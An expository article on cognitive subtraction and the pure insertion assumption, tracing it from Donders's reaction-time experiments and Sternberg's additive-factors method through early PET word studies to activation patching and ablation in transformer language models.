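# Cognitive subtraction and the pure insertion assumption: from reaction times and brain scans to prompt contrasts in language models

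## What it means to subtract one task from another

Cognitive subtraction is a method for measuring a mental operation that never occurs on its own. An experimenter picks two tasks that should differ only in that operation, takes the same measurement during each, and attributes the difference to the operation. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced the method in the 1860s using reaction times, and brain-imaging researchers adopted it in the 1980s. Language model researchers now do something very similar when they compare a model's internal activity on two nearly identical prompts. All these uses rely on the assumption, which psychologists call pure insertion, that adding the operation doesn't change the rest of the task.

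A walk to the station is enough to show the reasoning. Suppose the walk takes 12 minutes on an ordinary day and 14 minutes on a day when the walker stops to post a letter. How long does posting a letter take? Two minutes, presumably, and the inference goes like this:

1. Task B (walk and post) is task A (walk) plus one operation, p (posting).
2. Task A takes 12 minutes.
3. Task B takes 14 minutes.
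4. So p takes B − A, which is two minutes.

The difference between the two measurements is called a contrast, and task A, the condition that the experimenter subtracts, is the baseline. The subtraction depends on the first line, which neither measurement tests, because the total could be 14 minutes even if that line were false. For example, the postbox might be down a side street, so that B also contains a detour that accounts for some of the two minutes. Or the walker might have worried about the train and hurried after posting the letter, so that the walking took 11 minutes and the posting three.

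The detour is a confound, a difference between the conditions other than the intended operation. The hurrying is a different problem, because p changed how the operations in A ran. A third problem is that the measurement may be on a scale where effects are not additive.

### Pure insertion

Suppose task A consists of operations a1, a2 and so on. Pure insertion holds if task B consists of exactly those operations plus an added operation p, and if each of the old operations runs in B just as it did in A. The neuroimaging researchers Friston and Price describe it similarly in *Modules and brain mapping*, as the assumption that the extra process changes none of the existing processes and elicits no new ones. The condition that no new processes appear is easy to forget. A person who has to name a picture as well as look at it may also check that the name is right, even though the task's designers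 didn't include that step.

To get a number from this, we must also assume that the processes' contributions to the measurement add. The psychologist Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, lists this as one of three hypotheses behind a simple subtraction. The other two are that the first task uses process α and that the second uses both α and β. If all three are true, the first measurement estimates the contribution of α and the difference estimates that of β. But Sternberg points out that these estimates don't test the hypotheses. Two measurements always determine two unknowns. Walks of 12 and 14 minutes give an estimate of two minutes for the letter, and walks of 12 and 40 minutes would have given 28 minutes with no sign of a problem. Durations would at least contradict the theory if task B took less time than task A, since no operation takes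 negative time. Blood flow and network activations can go down as well as up, so they don't provide even that check.

Experimenters have long dealt with confounds by matching the two conditions as closely as they can. In *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on measuring brain activity with light, Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) use the example of comparing faces with houses. The two sets of pictures should have the same brightness, contrast and colours, and the same variety, so 30 different faces should be compared with 30 different houses, not five. The researchers also advise against using rest as a baseline, because people with nothing to do plan their shopping or think about other people, and the experimenter can't control which. Subtracting rest from a task therefore removes an unknown and varying set of operations.

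Matching doesn't solve the problem of the hurrying walker, though. Even if two conditions differ only in p, p can still change how everything else runs.

### Four cells instead of two

To see whether the effect of p depends on the setting, the experimenter has to measure it in more than one. The simplest way is a factorial design, which runs every combination of two or more factors. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the second factor, q, is a heavy suitcase. The first digit in each Y shows whether the letter is present (1) or absent (0), and the second digit shows the same for the suitcase.

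| | No letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| No suitcase | Y00 = 12 min | Y10 = 14 min |
| Suitcase | Y01 = 16 min | Y11 = 21 min |

Without the suitcase, posting the letter adds Y10 − Y00 = 2 minutes. With the suitcase it adds Y11 − Y01 = 5 minutes, perhaps because the walker has to put the case down, dig out the letter and set off again with a tired arm. Statisticians call these two figures simple effects. Their average, 3.5 minutes, is the main effect of the letter. The difference between them is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other:

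interaction = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 21 − 14 − 16 + 12 = 3 minutes.

Now suppose an experimenter only ever studies people with suitcases. This experimenter has the bottom row of the table, subtracts 16 from 21, and reports that posting a letter takes five minutes. Rearranging the definition of the interaction shows what that figure contains:

Y11 − Y01 = (Y10 − Y00) + interaction = 2 + 3 = 5.

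The identity holds for any four numbers. A single subtraction gives the effect of p alone plus the interaction of p with whatever was already in the baseline, and the bottom row alone cannot separate the two. An effect of 8 with an interaction of −3 would also have given 5. An effect of 2 with an interaction of −2 would have given zero, and the experimenter would have wrongly concluded that posting letters takes no time.

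Friston had made this case against subtraction in brain imaging some years earlier. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), which he wrote with several colleagues, defines pure insertion as the claim that the cognitive components of a task do not interact, and argues that this is false of the brain. It proposes factorial experiments, using the main effect as the best estimate of what a component does independently of the others, and the interaction to see how components combine. This is better than a bare subtraction because it at least shows the interaction. The main effect still needs careful interpretation. In the table it is 3.5 minutes, but nobody took 3.5 minutes to post a letter, and the figure would change if the experimenter chose a heavier suitcase.

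The four cells can show whether the effect of p depends on q, but not whether it depends on parts of the task that are in all four cells, such as the walk itself. A walker who always hurries after posting a letter, with or without a suitcase, produces no interaction. Neither does a postbox that always requires the same detour. To detect the hurrying, someone would have to post letters without walking anywhere. Many mental operations can't be tested this way, because nobody can, for instance, name a picture without seeing it.

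Total response time can look additive even when inserting an operation changes other stages of a task. *The Impact of Inserting an Additional Mental Process* (2018) reports a two-by-two experiment in which people had to replace a letter with a number from memory, multiply two numbers, do both, or do neither. Response times showed no sign that pure insertion had failed, and neither did the averaged EEG, the electrical signal from the scalp. The researchers then divided the EEG of each trial into successive stages and estimated how long each stage lasted. In this analysis, inserting either operation did affect other stages. One way this can happen is that one stage gets longer while another gets shorter, so the changes cancel out in the total.

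An interaction of zero is weaker evidence for pure insertion than it looks. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, the neuroscientist Henson makes the related point that when a single measure mixes several processes, experimenters cannot tell from the additive effects of two factors whether there is more than one module.

### Effects that add on one scale and not on another

A large interaction can disappear when the measurement scale changes. In a second invented example, in arbitrary units, Y00 = 10, Y10 = 20, Y01 = 30 and Y11 = 60. Adding p raises the measurement by 10 without q and by 30 with q, so the interaction is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20, twice the effect of p alone. But p doubles the measurement in both cases. In base-10 logarithms, the four values are 1.000, 1.301, 1.477 and 1.778, so p adds 0.301 each time and the interaction is zero.

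Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a measured quantity is interesting only insofar as it reflects some theoretical component, so conclusions need some account of how the quantity maps onto the component. *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, a later survey of the problem by Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), gives an example from driving. On a trip of 100 km, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal in speed but unequal in time, and both descriptions are correct.

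The same thing happens with response times. In the diffusion model, a standard account of quick two-way choices, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the "drift rate" is the quality of that evidence. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that, in this model, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in drift rate than slowing from 600 to 650. If the whole difference lies in drift rate, an experimenter who finds that blurring words slows young and old readers by the same number of milliseconds would be wrong to conclude that blur affects them equally.

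Memory experiments provide the reverse case. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes people who learn a word list either well or poorly and recall it after a short or a long delay. The longer delay lowers the proportion of words recalled by 0.16 after good learning and by 0.30 after poor learning, which is an interaction. But learning and delay can produce this pattern even if their effects on underlying memory strength are purely additive, provided the relation between strength and recall is nonlinear. So although recall fell faster after poor learning, it does not follow that memory faded faster.

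Only crossover interactions, in which an effect reverses direction, survive every such change of scale. Suppose posting a letter added two minutes without the suitcase (12 to 14) but saved a minute with it (16 to 15). Any rescaling that keeps larger values larger will leave the first effect positive and the second negative, so the two can never become equal. The interaction in the table is not a crossover, so rescaling can remove it. If we relabel its cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, in the same order, the interaction is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. This is a problem only when the minutes stand in for something else, such as effort, but psychologists nearly always measure time for that sort of reason.

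The measurement scale can also distort a subtraction, even when pure insertion holds. Sternberg considers a measured activation that grows as the logarithm of the underlying neural activity. If the added process contributes 100 units of neural activity to a baseline of 100, the reading rises from 2.000 to 2.301 (in base 10), a difference of 0.301. With a baseline of 900, the same addition raises the reading from 2.954 to 3.000, a difference of 0.046. Undoing the logarithm before subtracting gives 100 in both cases, but this requires knowing that the relation is logarithmic, which can't be determined from the two readings alone.

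### Response times and blood

A response time is the interval between a stimulus and the reaction to it. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) calls this a composite measure because several processes contribute to it. Interpreting it requires a rule for how those contributions combine. Addition is a reasonable rule if each process finishes before the next begins. If two processes overlap in time, the added one may lengthen the response time by less than its own duration, or not at all.

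Brain scanners mostly measure the supply of blood to active tissue. Positron emission tomography (PET) can track blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) relies on haemoglobin having different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. After neurons fire, fresh blood flows in and the share of oxygenated haemoglobin rises. Jones and colleagues put the peak at about five seconds after the neural activity begins, whereas a mental operation may last only a fraction of a second. But the scanner measures each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, separately, so one pair of tasks yields thousands of subtractions.

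Shulman and Rothman (2019), in *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, write the model behind these subtractions as an equation. Slightly simplified, the activity in voxel i during task j is

N(i, j) = resting activity + b(i, j, 1) + b(i, j, 2) + …,

with one term b for each mental process that the task uses. Subtracting one task from another cancels the resting activity, and cancels each shared process as well, provided that its b is the same in both tasks. That proviso is pure insertion again, voxel by voxel. The amounts involved are lopsided: Shulman and Rothman report that the resting term is generally about ten times as large as the increments that researchers credit to cognitive processes. A small change in how the "unchanged" part of the brain's activity runs could therefore be as large as the effect that the experimenter is after.

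### Inside a transformer

With a language model, the experimenter can read every internal number exactly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network holds a long list of numbers for each token. In each of a stack of layers, components compute results from this list and add them to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. One type of component, the attention head, moves information between positions by assigning a weight to each token so far and adding a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

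A typical experiment uses a minimal pair, two inputs that differ as little as possible except in the property under study, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The first is the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest (the answer "Paris"), and the second is the corrupted prompt. The usual measurement is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Scale matters here too, because equal changes in logit difference can produce unequal changes in probability. If only these two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 moves the probability of "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 2 to 4 moves the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98.

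The residual stream is a sum, so the difference between its values on two prompts is the sum of the differences in what each component contributed. Those differences may not be limited to the operation that the experimenter meant to change, because later components read the total through nonlinear functions. The output of an attention head in the tenth layer can therefore depend on what heads in the third layer added.

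In the simplest contrast in a transformer, the experimenter runs both prompts, records the output of an attention head each time, and subtracts one output from the other. Like a brain scan, this method only records activity, so a difference it finds between the prompts may have no effect on the answer.

An alternative is to intervene on the model with activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and replaces a component's output with its output from the other prompt. Suppose the logit difference is +5 on the clean prompt and −5 on the corrupted one (invented numbers again). Putting a head's clean output into the corrupted run is called denoising. If this raises the logit difference from −5 to −1, that head alone has restored 4 of the 10 points between the two runs. Putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run is called noising. This might lower the logit difference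 only from +5 to +4, because other heads still carry the information about France. Denoising measures the head's effect while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, and noising measures it while the rest runs on the clean prompt, so the two results need not agree.

Ablation is a blunter form of subtraction, in which the experimenter removes a component's contribution and measures how the output changes. Removing the contribution can mean setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input, and each choice is a different baseline. Even zero, which sounds the most neutral, can put the model in a state it would not otherwise reach, because an attention head may never output zero in ordinary use.

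Researchers can also intervene on a brain, but much less precisely. Sternberg describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses to one area of the cortex disturbed judgements of how rough a surface felt, while pulses to another disturbed judgements of the distance between raised dots. He admires the result but notes that it leaves open whether either task breaks down into separate operations. An intervention on a transformer has the same limit. It can establish that the answer depended on a particular head's output under those conditions, but researchers still have to infer what the head was computing from the choice of prompts. Replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the country, but also the language, the currency of 1990, the frequency of the word in the training text and everything else the model associates with the two names, and a patch can transfer any of these differences.

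## Donders's reaction-time experiments

Donders took the idea of subtraction from work on nerves. In 1850 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz stimulated the nerve of a frog's muscle at two points, one close to the muscle and one farther away, and timed how long the muscle took to contract. The difference was the time the signal took to travel between the two points, which gave a speed of about 100 feet per second. Helmholtz then did a similar experiment on people, stimulating the skin at points nearer to and farther from the brain and asking the person to respond with a movement as quickly as possible. He attributed the difference in reaction time to the extra length of nerve.

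In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868), Donders accepted Helmholtz's frog experiment but not his human one. The human experiment works only if the brain takes equally long to deal with a shock wherever on the body it lands, and Donders thought this unlikely. Helmholtz's subtraction would count any difference in the brain's processing time as travel time in the nerves. This is the same problem as in the example of the hurrying walker.

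Donders wanted to know how long mental processes take. The astronomer Adolph Hirsch had already timed people's fastest reactions to sounds, sights and touches, which took about 200 milliseconds according to Wontorra's *Early Apparatus-Based Experimental Psychology*. But Donders counted twelve steps between a stimulus and a response, most of them in the sense organs, nerves and muscles. After allowing for travel time in the nerves, he concluded that perceiving and deciding took less than a tenth of a second, but the data could not show that they took any time at all. So he decided to insert an extra mental operation into the reaction and measure how much longer the reaction took.

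### Shocks, lights and vowels

Donders and his student Johan Jacob de Jaager began with electric shocks to the feet. The person responded with the hand on the same side as the shocked foot. In the condition Donders called a, the person knew in advance which foot would be shocked, and in b they didn't. Not knowing added 66 milliseconds to the reaction time, after a correction for the left hand, which was 9 milliseconds slower than the right. Donders described the added operation as the decision of a dilemma and the act of will that followed from it.

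Donders used speech for most of his later experiments. Two people sat at the mouth of a phonautograph, a device in which sound moved a pen. One called out a syllable and the other repeated it as fast as possible, while a hand-turned cylinder carried blackened paper past the pen. A tuning fork traced a wave on the same paper at 261 vibrations per second. Donders counted the vibrations between the start of the call and the start of the answer, so the cylinder could turn unevenly without spoiling the measurement. Each vibration lasted 3.8 milliseconds, and he could read the trace to a fifth of a vibration, and sometimes a tenth.

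*Twee werktuigen tot bepaling van den tijd voor psychische processen benoodigd*, Donders's paper on his two instruments, describes a bar he designed for responses by hand. The person held it between two fingers and knocked it to the left or right. Donders preferred the bar to an electric key because the electromagnet in the key's circuit added a variable delay.

The table shows how much longer b took than a, calculated from averages. The figure for lights is the mean for five people, whose differences ranged from 122 to 184 milliseconds. Donders was the slowest, and remarked that he was twice as old as the others.

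| Stimulus | Response | Possible stimuli | b − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to left or right foot | Hand on the same side | 2 | 66 ms |
| Red or white light | Right or left hand | 2 | 154 ms |
| Written vowel | Say it | 2 | 166 ms |
| Written vowel | Say it | 5 | 170 ms |
| Spoken vowel | Repeat it | 2 | 56 ms |
| Spoken vowel | Repeat it | 5 | 83 ms |

A two-way decision thus took from 56 to 166 milliseconds. Donders attributed much of this variation to practice. People have repeated sounds all their lives, but the rule "right hand for red" is arbitrary. When he asked people to respond with the left hand to a shock on the right foot, or the reverse, they slowed down and often made mistakes.

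None of this contradicts pure insertion, because telling red from white may be a different operation from telling one vowel from another. But it does mean there was no single "time of a decision" to find, since each result was specific to the stimuli, the responses and the rule connecting them.

### The c task and the subtraction

The difference in reaction time between tasks b and a covers two operations, recognising the stimulus and choosing the response. To separate them, Donders devised a third task, c, in which the caller might say any of several syllables but the listener answered only one, such as "ki". The listener could hold the mouth ready for "ki" throughout, as in the a task, and only had to breathe out on hearing it. Donders concluded that c required recognition but no choice of response. In modern terms, a is a simple reaction task, b is a choice reaction task and c is a go/no-go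 task.

His assumptions amount to three equations, in which R is everything that the three tasks share:

a = R

c = R + recognition

b = R + recognition + choice

So c − a should give the recognition time and b − c the choice time. On one August evening, with a man named Hamer calling and Donders answering, they ran all three tasks in an order that spread fatigue evenly among them. Donders reported these times in milliseconds:

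| Task | Average | Fastest |
|---|---|---|
| a: known syllable | 201 | 170.5 |
| c: answer only one syllable | 237 | 212.6 |
| b: repeat any syllable | 284 | 237.5 |

Subtracting the average times gives 237 − 201 = 36 milliseconds for recognition and 284 − 237 = 47 for choice. Subtracting the fastest times gives 42 for recognition and 25 for choice, which reverses their order. Donders considered the fastest reactions the purest, because any distraction makes a reaction longer, but he worried that a few might be false starts. He therefore took the midpoint of the two estimates for each, which gave 39 milliseconds for recognition and about 36 for choice.

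Donders also reported his times more precisely than his data justify. He made 38 measurements that evening, on three rolls of paper. Converting his vibration counts roll by roll gives recognition times of 16, 42 and 45 milliseconds. He printed one roll in full, so a reader can estimate the uncertainty. It has five usable reactions for a, ranging from 172 to 230 milliseconds, and four for c. The difference between their averages is 45 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 15. That is reasonable evidence that c took longer than a, but very little evidence about how much longer. The only subject was Donders himself, who had devised the theory.

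### Wundt's and Külpe's objections

Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the psychology laboratory at Leipzig, doubted that the c task involved no choice. The listener still has to choose between speaking and keeping silent, even without having to choose between syllables. If Wundt was right, then c − a contains recognition plus the decision to respond, and b − c contains the choice among several responses minus that decision, so neither difference isolates what Donders wanted. The total, b − a, is unaffected because it doesn't use c.

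Cattell, an American psychologist who worked with Wundt, ran experiments in which people responded when they recognised a white surface and otherwise did nothing. By his count, these reactions also included a choice time of about 30 milliseconds for one observer and 50 for another. Cattell used different stimuli and people from Donders, but a choice of that length would leave little or none of Donders's 36 milliseconds for recognition.

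Donders himself noticed that keeping silent was hard. Many of his subjects called out when they shouldn't have, and he discarded the whole series after a single such error, because someone who answers the wrong syllable may also be answering the right one before recognising it. The rule is sensible, but it selects for people who are holding themselves back. The b task doesn't require the same restraint, since every syllable gets an answer.

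*Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, reports that some later experiments found shorter average times for the choice task than for the go/no-go task. Donders's equations then give a negative time for choosing a response. The chapter attributes this to practice. People get faster at almost any task they repeat, so two tasks are comparable only if people are equally expert at both. Wundt's objection offers another explanation, that deciding whether to respond can take longer than deciding which response to make. The averages alone can't show which explanation is right, but under either one the choice task is not the go/no-go task with something added.

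Oswald Külpe, an associate of Wundt's, had a more general objection. He argued that a new instruction changes how a person prepares before the stimulus arrives, and that this changes the whole reaction rather than inserting a step into the old one. If so, b − a is the difference between two reactions and need not be the duration of any operation in either.

Donders's paper contains good evidence for this, although he drew other conclusions from it. He considered whether c − a might measure only how much longer it takes to recognise a sound than to hear it. He replied that people in the a task don't wait until they hear the sound. They are so tightly prepared that someone expecting a light will react to a noise, an electric shock or any other strong impression. He concluded that c − a ran from the first moment of awareness to full recognition. But a listener in the c task can't be prepared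 in this way, because he would then answer every syllable. The c task involves a different kind of readiness from the start, so R is not the same in the two equations.

The other piece of evidence comes from written vowels. In the b task, five written vowels added 170 milliseconds and five spoken ones added 83, as the earlier table shows. In the c task, the recognition times were almost the same. If recognition takes about 40 milliseconds for both, choosing which vowel to say must take about 130 milliseconds after reading and about 45 after hearing, even though the possible responses are the same five vowels.

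Donders explained this by preparation. In the c task people could keep an image of the one relevant letter in mind and check whether the new letter matched it. In the b task they had to avoid picturing any letter, to be equally ready for all five. This seems plausible, and it means that b − c is not a valid measure of choice. Checking for a match with one expected letter is quicker than identifying an unexpected one, so b − c also includes the difference in time between two kinds of recognition.

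Preparation was also difficult to study directly. Lange, writing about simple reactions, considered a person's "anticipatory tension" harder to measure than differences in reaction time. An experimenter who suspects that a new instruction has changed this tension therefore can't just measure the change and subtract its effect.

### Sternberg's additive-factors method

In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969), Sternberg proposed a way to look for separate operations without adding or removing any. His additive-factors method works as follows:

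1. Choose one task and keep its instructions the same throughout.
2. Choose two factors that seem likely to affect different operations.
3. Time people in all four combinations of the two factors.
4. Calculate the interaction.
5. If it is zero, infer that the factors affect separate stages. If it isn't, infer that they affect at least one stage in common.

A stage is an operation that finishes before the next one starts. *Timing the Brain* (Posner, 2005) describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Dehaene supposed that they first identify the number, then compare it with five and then select a response. He tried to affect identification by showing the number as either a digit or a written word, and comparison by using numbers close to five, such as six, or far from it, such as nine.

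If the stages run one after another, the reaction time is

T = I(notation) + C(distance) + R,

where I is the time to identify the number, C is the time to compare it with five and R is everything else. Changing from a digit to a word changes only I, so it adds the same number of milliseconds whether the number is near five or far from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "9" takes 400 milliseconds, "6" takes 460 and "nine" takes 440. The theory then predicts 500 for "six", because 440 + 460 − 400 = 500. If "six" took 530, the 30 milliseconds of interaction would suggest that notation and distance have some stage in common, perhaps because people find it harder to compare numbers when they see them as words.

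In Dehaene's experiment the effects were additive, and so was the effect of responding with the dominant or nondominant hand, which he had varied to influence response selection. Posner takes this additivity as a sign of serial stages.

The method does not assume pure insertion, because participants identify, compare and respond in every condition, and the factors only make these operations easier or harder. Külpe's objection is also much weaker if the experimenter mixes the conditions at random, since a person who doesn't know whether "6" or "nine" will come next can't prepare differently for the two.

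But Sternberg keeps Donders's assumption that operations follow one another and their durations add up. His method also requires each factor to change how long a stage takes without changing what it passes to the next stage. If a blurred digit took longer to identify and also left the person less sure what it was, the comparison might slow down too, and blur would then interact with distance even though identification and comparison were separate stages.

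Donders wanted to measure how long each stage lasts, which this method does not do. In the invented example, the 60-millisecond difference between "9" and "6" is the extra time needed for a harder comparison, but the whole comparison could take 100 milliseconds or 300. The method gives researchers a list of stages and the factors that affect them, which they can use to study, for instance, which stage nicotine or lack of sleep slows down.

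Additive effects are also only indirect evidence for stages, because Henson's warning about mixed measures applies and changes in two stages can cancel out. Measurement scale is less of a problem than usual because the theory is about durations. Posner points out that many tasks involve operations that run at the same time or feed back into earlier ones. Brain-imaging researchers later used the same factorial logic to test whether two operations have additive effects on blood flow.

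A related technique is intermediate between Donders's method and Sternberg's. In an example from *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing*, people look for the letter N among either 4 or 16 letters. Dividing the extra time for the larger display by the 12 additional letters gives the time to scan one letter. The chapter classes this as an additive-factors method, but it is a subtraction in which the experimenter adds more of an operation that the task already includes. This requires a milder assumption than adding a new operation would, since people have the same instructions and look for the same letter in both displays.

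The estimate still depends on describing the operation correctly. The chapter describes people as scanning until they find the N. If they do, then when the N is present they check an average of 2.5 letters out of 4 and 8.5 out of 16. They therefore check only six more letters in the larger display, and dividing the extra time by 12 makes scanning look twice as fast as it is.

### Reaction-time tests of pure insertion

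Psychologists returned to Donders's assumption in the 1980s and 1990s and tested it directly. Gottsdanker and Shragg's *Verification of Donders' Subtraction Method* (1985) supported it. Such a result matters because the historical objections show only how insertion could fail, and it may well hold for some pairs of tasks. But evidence that a choice of hand can be added without changing the rest of a task doesn't show that multiplication can be.

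In 1994, Ilan and Miller found that pure insertion failed in a mental rotation task. When people have to judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image, they seem to turn it upright in the mind first, and they take longer the further it is tilted. Upright letters need no turning, so under pure insertion people should judge them equally fast whether or not the task also includes tilted letters. In the experiment, people judged upright letters more slowly when the task included tilted ones.

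This is a neat test because the letter, the judgement and the response are all the same, and the trials that show the effect don't require rotation. Presumably people who expect tilted letters first check which way up each letter is, or prepare less fully to respond, but the slowing is there whichever explanation is right. An experimenter who subtracted the time for a task with only upright letters from the time for tilted letters would count this slowing as part of the rotation time. Comparing tilted and upright letters within the same mixed task avoids this error, and is close to what Sternberg recommends.

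Ulrich, Mattes and Miller (1999), in *Donders's assumption of pure insertion*, measured how forcefully people responded as well as how quickly. Donders's equations put the motor response in R, which all three tasks share. If recognition and choice only delay the response, people should press equally hard in tasks a, b and c. A difference in force would show that the tasks also differ in how people prepare or carry out the movement. Reaction times can't show this because they end when the movement begins. Equal force would be weaker evidence for pure insertion, because perception could differ between the tasks without affecting the press.

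Measurements of response force, like the EEG recordings in the experiment on inserting multiplication, give information about processing that the total reaction time doesn't. Reaction times alone can refute pure insertion for a pair of tasks, as the slowing in Ilan and Miller's experiment did, but a plausible difference between two reaction times can't confirm it.

### Travelling waves

Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, object to subtraction because of how activity moves through the cortex. They quote Donders's passage about the room with several doors as an admission of the limits of his own method. Donders was criticising Helmholtz's experiments on the skin in that passage, although the point applies to both methods.

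Their main target is an assumption they call space–time separability. Researchers who record from many places on the head usually treat a response as a fixed map multiplied by a time course:

A(t, x) = f(t) × g(x).

Here t is time, x is position, g gives the strength at each place and f gives the rise and fall they all share. A travelling wave has a different form, more like cos(αt + ζx), and its peak moves, like a wave of people standing up in a stadium. Alexander and colleagues report that patterns about as long as the recording array, 10 to 30 centimetres, accounted for 62% of the variance in phase (the point each place has reached in its cycle) in magnetic recordings and 69% in EEG.

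Waves cause trouble when researchers average over many trials, because their direction can change from one trial to the next. Suppose that half the waves run left and half run right, with the same size and speed. Their average is

½ cos(αt + ζx) + ½ cos(αt − ζx) = cos(αt) × cos(ζx).

This is a stationary pattern, a fixed map multiplied by a time course. The average is always zero at some places, even though every wave passed through them at full strength. A researcher who subtracted one such average from another would be comparing two patterns that never occurred. Alexander and colleagues show something similar in one person's recordings, where the overall average was static but groups of similar trials included moving waves.

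This is a serious problem for averaged recordings, but the objection is narrower than the title suggests. Waves can still add. The wave cos(αt + ζx) equals cos(αt)cos(ζx) − sin(αt)sin(ζx), a sum of two fixed maps with different time courses. Alexander and colleagues object to subtracting in fixed coordinates, but they accept subtraction once researchers have aligned the waves, which requires working out their direction and speed from the data.

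They also suggest that perception and action are probably not separable either, so a button press should be treated as part of a longer trajectory, but they offer no new reaction-time experiment to test this. Donders recorded a single duration on each trial and had no map to average, so the objection applies more to researchers who subtract one brain image from another.

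## The first PET studies of single words

Brain scanning gave researchers a new quantity to subtract. In PET, researchers inject a person with water labelled with radioactive oxygen. Each atom that decays releases a positron, which soon meets an electron and produces two gamma rays travelling in opposite directions. Detectors around the head register the pairs, and a computer works out where they came from. Tissue with more blood flow receives more of the water, so the scan maps blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of neural activity. Raichle, in *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* (1998), recalls that William Landau, who worked on an early version of the technique for animals, compared it to working out what a factory does from its water supply and its sewage.

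A scan takes a little under a minute and produces one image. If a person reads a word every second for 40 seconds, that image combines the brain activity for all 40 words and for every stage of seeing, understanding and speaking them. An experimenter therefore can't compare one word with the next, or the start of a response with its end, and can only compare a whole block of one task with a whole block of another. The tracer suits this kind of experiment because half of it decays every 123 seconds. After ten minutes only about 3% is left, so the same person can be scanned again on a different task.

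### Four tasks and three subtractions

In *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988) used four tasks, each meant to contain the previous one and add something to it. In the first, people looked at a small fixation mark. In the second, they saw or heard nouns without responding. In the third, they said each noun aloud, and in the fourth, they said a verb that went with it, such as "eat" for "cake". The team included the neurologist Raichle and the psychologist Posner, who later described Dehaene's number experiment.

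| Subtraction | What it was meant to isolate | Where blood flow rose |
|---|---|---|
| See or hear nouns − fixate | Taking in a word | Visual areas for written nouns, auditory areas for spoken ones |
| Say the noun − see or hear it | Producing speech | Motor and premotor cortex, and cortex near the insula |
| Say a verb − say the noun | Finding a word by its meaning | Left frontal cortex, anterior cingulate, right cerebellum |

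The insula is a region of cortex folded out of sight behind the temple, and the anterior cingulate lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A longer report by the same group, *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words* (1989), describes a small number of separate areas for word input, speech output, and tasks that make "semantic or attentional demands". The last subtraction can't separate semantic demands from attentional ones. The middle column of the table came from a theory of the tasks, not from the scans, which is one reason critics later called the method circular.

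The group averaged the images across people. With 16 people, averaging reduces random noise by a factor of four, and without it many of these changes would have been hard to see. But it also hides differences between individuals. If blood flow in a region rises by 6% in half the people and doesn't change in the rest, the average is the same as if it had risen by 3% in everyone.

Raichle reports that several areas near the midline of the brain, including the posterior cingulate, had less blood flow when people actively processed pictures or words than when they looked passively or lay still. As a baseline, passive viewing therefore has the same weakness as rest, since it includes brain activity that active tasks reduce.

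The 1988 study concluded that the brain has multiple, parallel routes between the areas that process the sight, sound, pronunciation and meaning of words. Written nouns raised blood flow in visual areas but not in the areas that responded to spoken nouns. This is evidence against an older theory, based on patients with brain damage, that readers must convert a written word into its sound before they can do much else with it. The evidence is only suggestive, since noise can hide a small change. Multiple routes would also be a problem for the ladder, because two tasks that both start with a printed word and end in speech may use different ones.

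### A region that became less active

The third subtraction treats saying a verb as saying a noun plus an extra operation. This seems reasonable because both tasks begin with a printed noun and end with a spoken word. If it were right, the brain areas people use to say nouns should be just as active when they say verbs.

Raichle, Fiez and colleagues, in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning* (1994), compared saying verbs for written nouns with reading the same kind of nouns aloud. As before, the verb task produced more activity in the anterior cingulate, the left frontal cortex and the right cerebellum, and this time also in the left posterior temporal cortex. But cortex around the insula on both sides, which was active when people read nouns aloud, was less active when they had to find verbs.

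One explanation is that a practised reader can go almost directly from the printed word "cake" to saying "cake". To say "eat", the reader has to hold that habitual response back, think of a verb, and say the verb instead. The two tasks would then look like this:

saying the noun = L + r

saying a verb = L + s

Here L is everything that they share, such as seeing the word and moving the mouth. The direct route from print to speech is r, and s is the search for a verb, including the effort of not saying the noun. The subtraction gives

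verb − noun = s − r.

The experimenter wanted s. The tasks don't nest, meaning that the harder one does not contain the easier one, so the experimenter gets a comparison of two routes. Some invented numbers show what this does to the map:

| Region | r | s | s − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | −3 |

The first region would appear in the image as the place where people find verbs. The second region contributes more to finding verbs than the third does, but it would not appear, because it contributes just as much to reading aloud. Only the third would hint at a problem, and only if the experimenter looked for decreases as well as increases.

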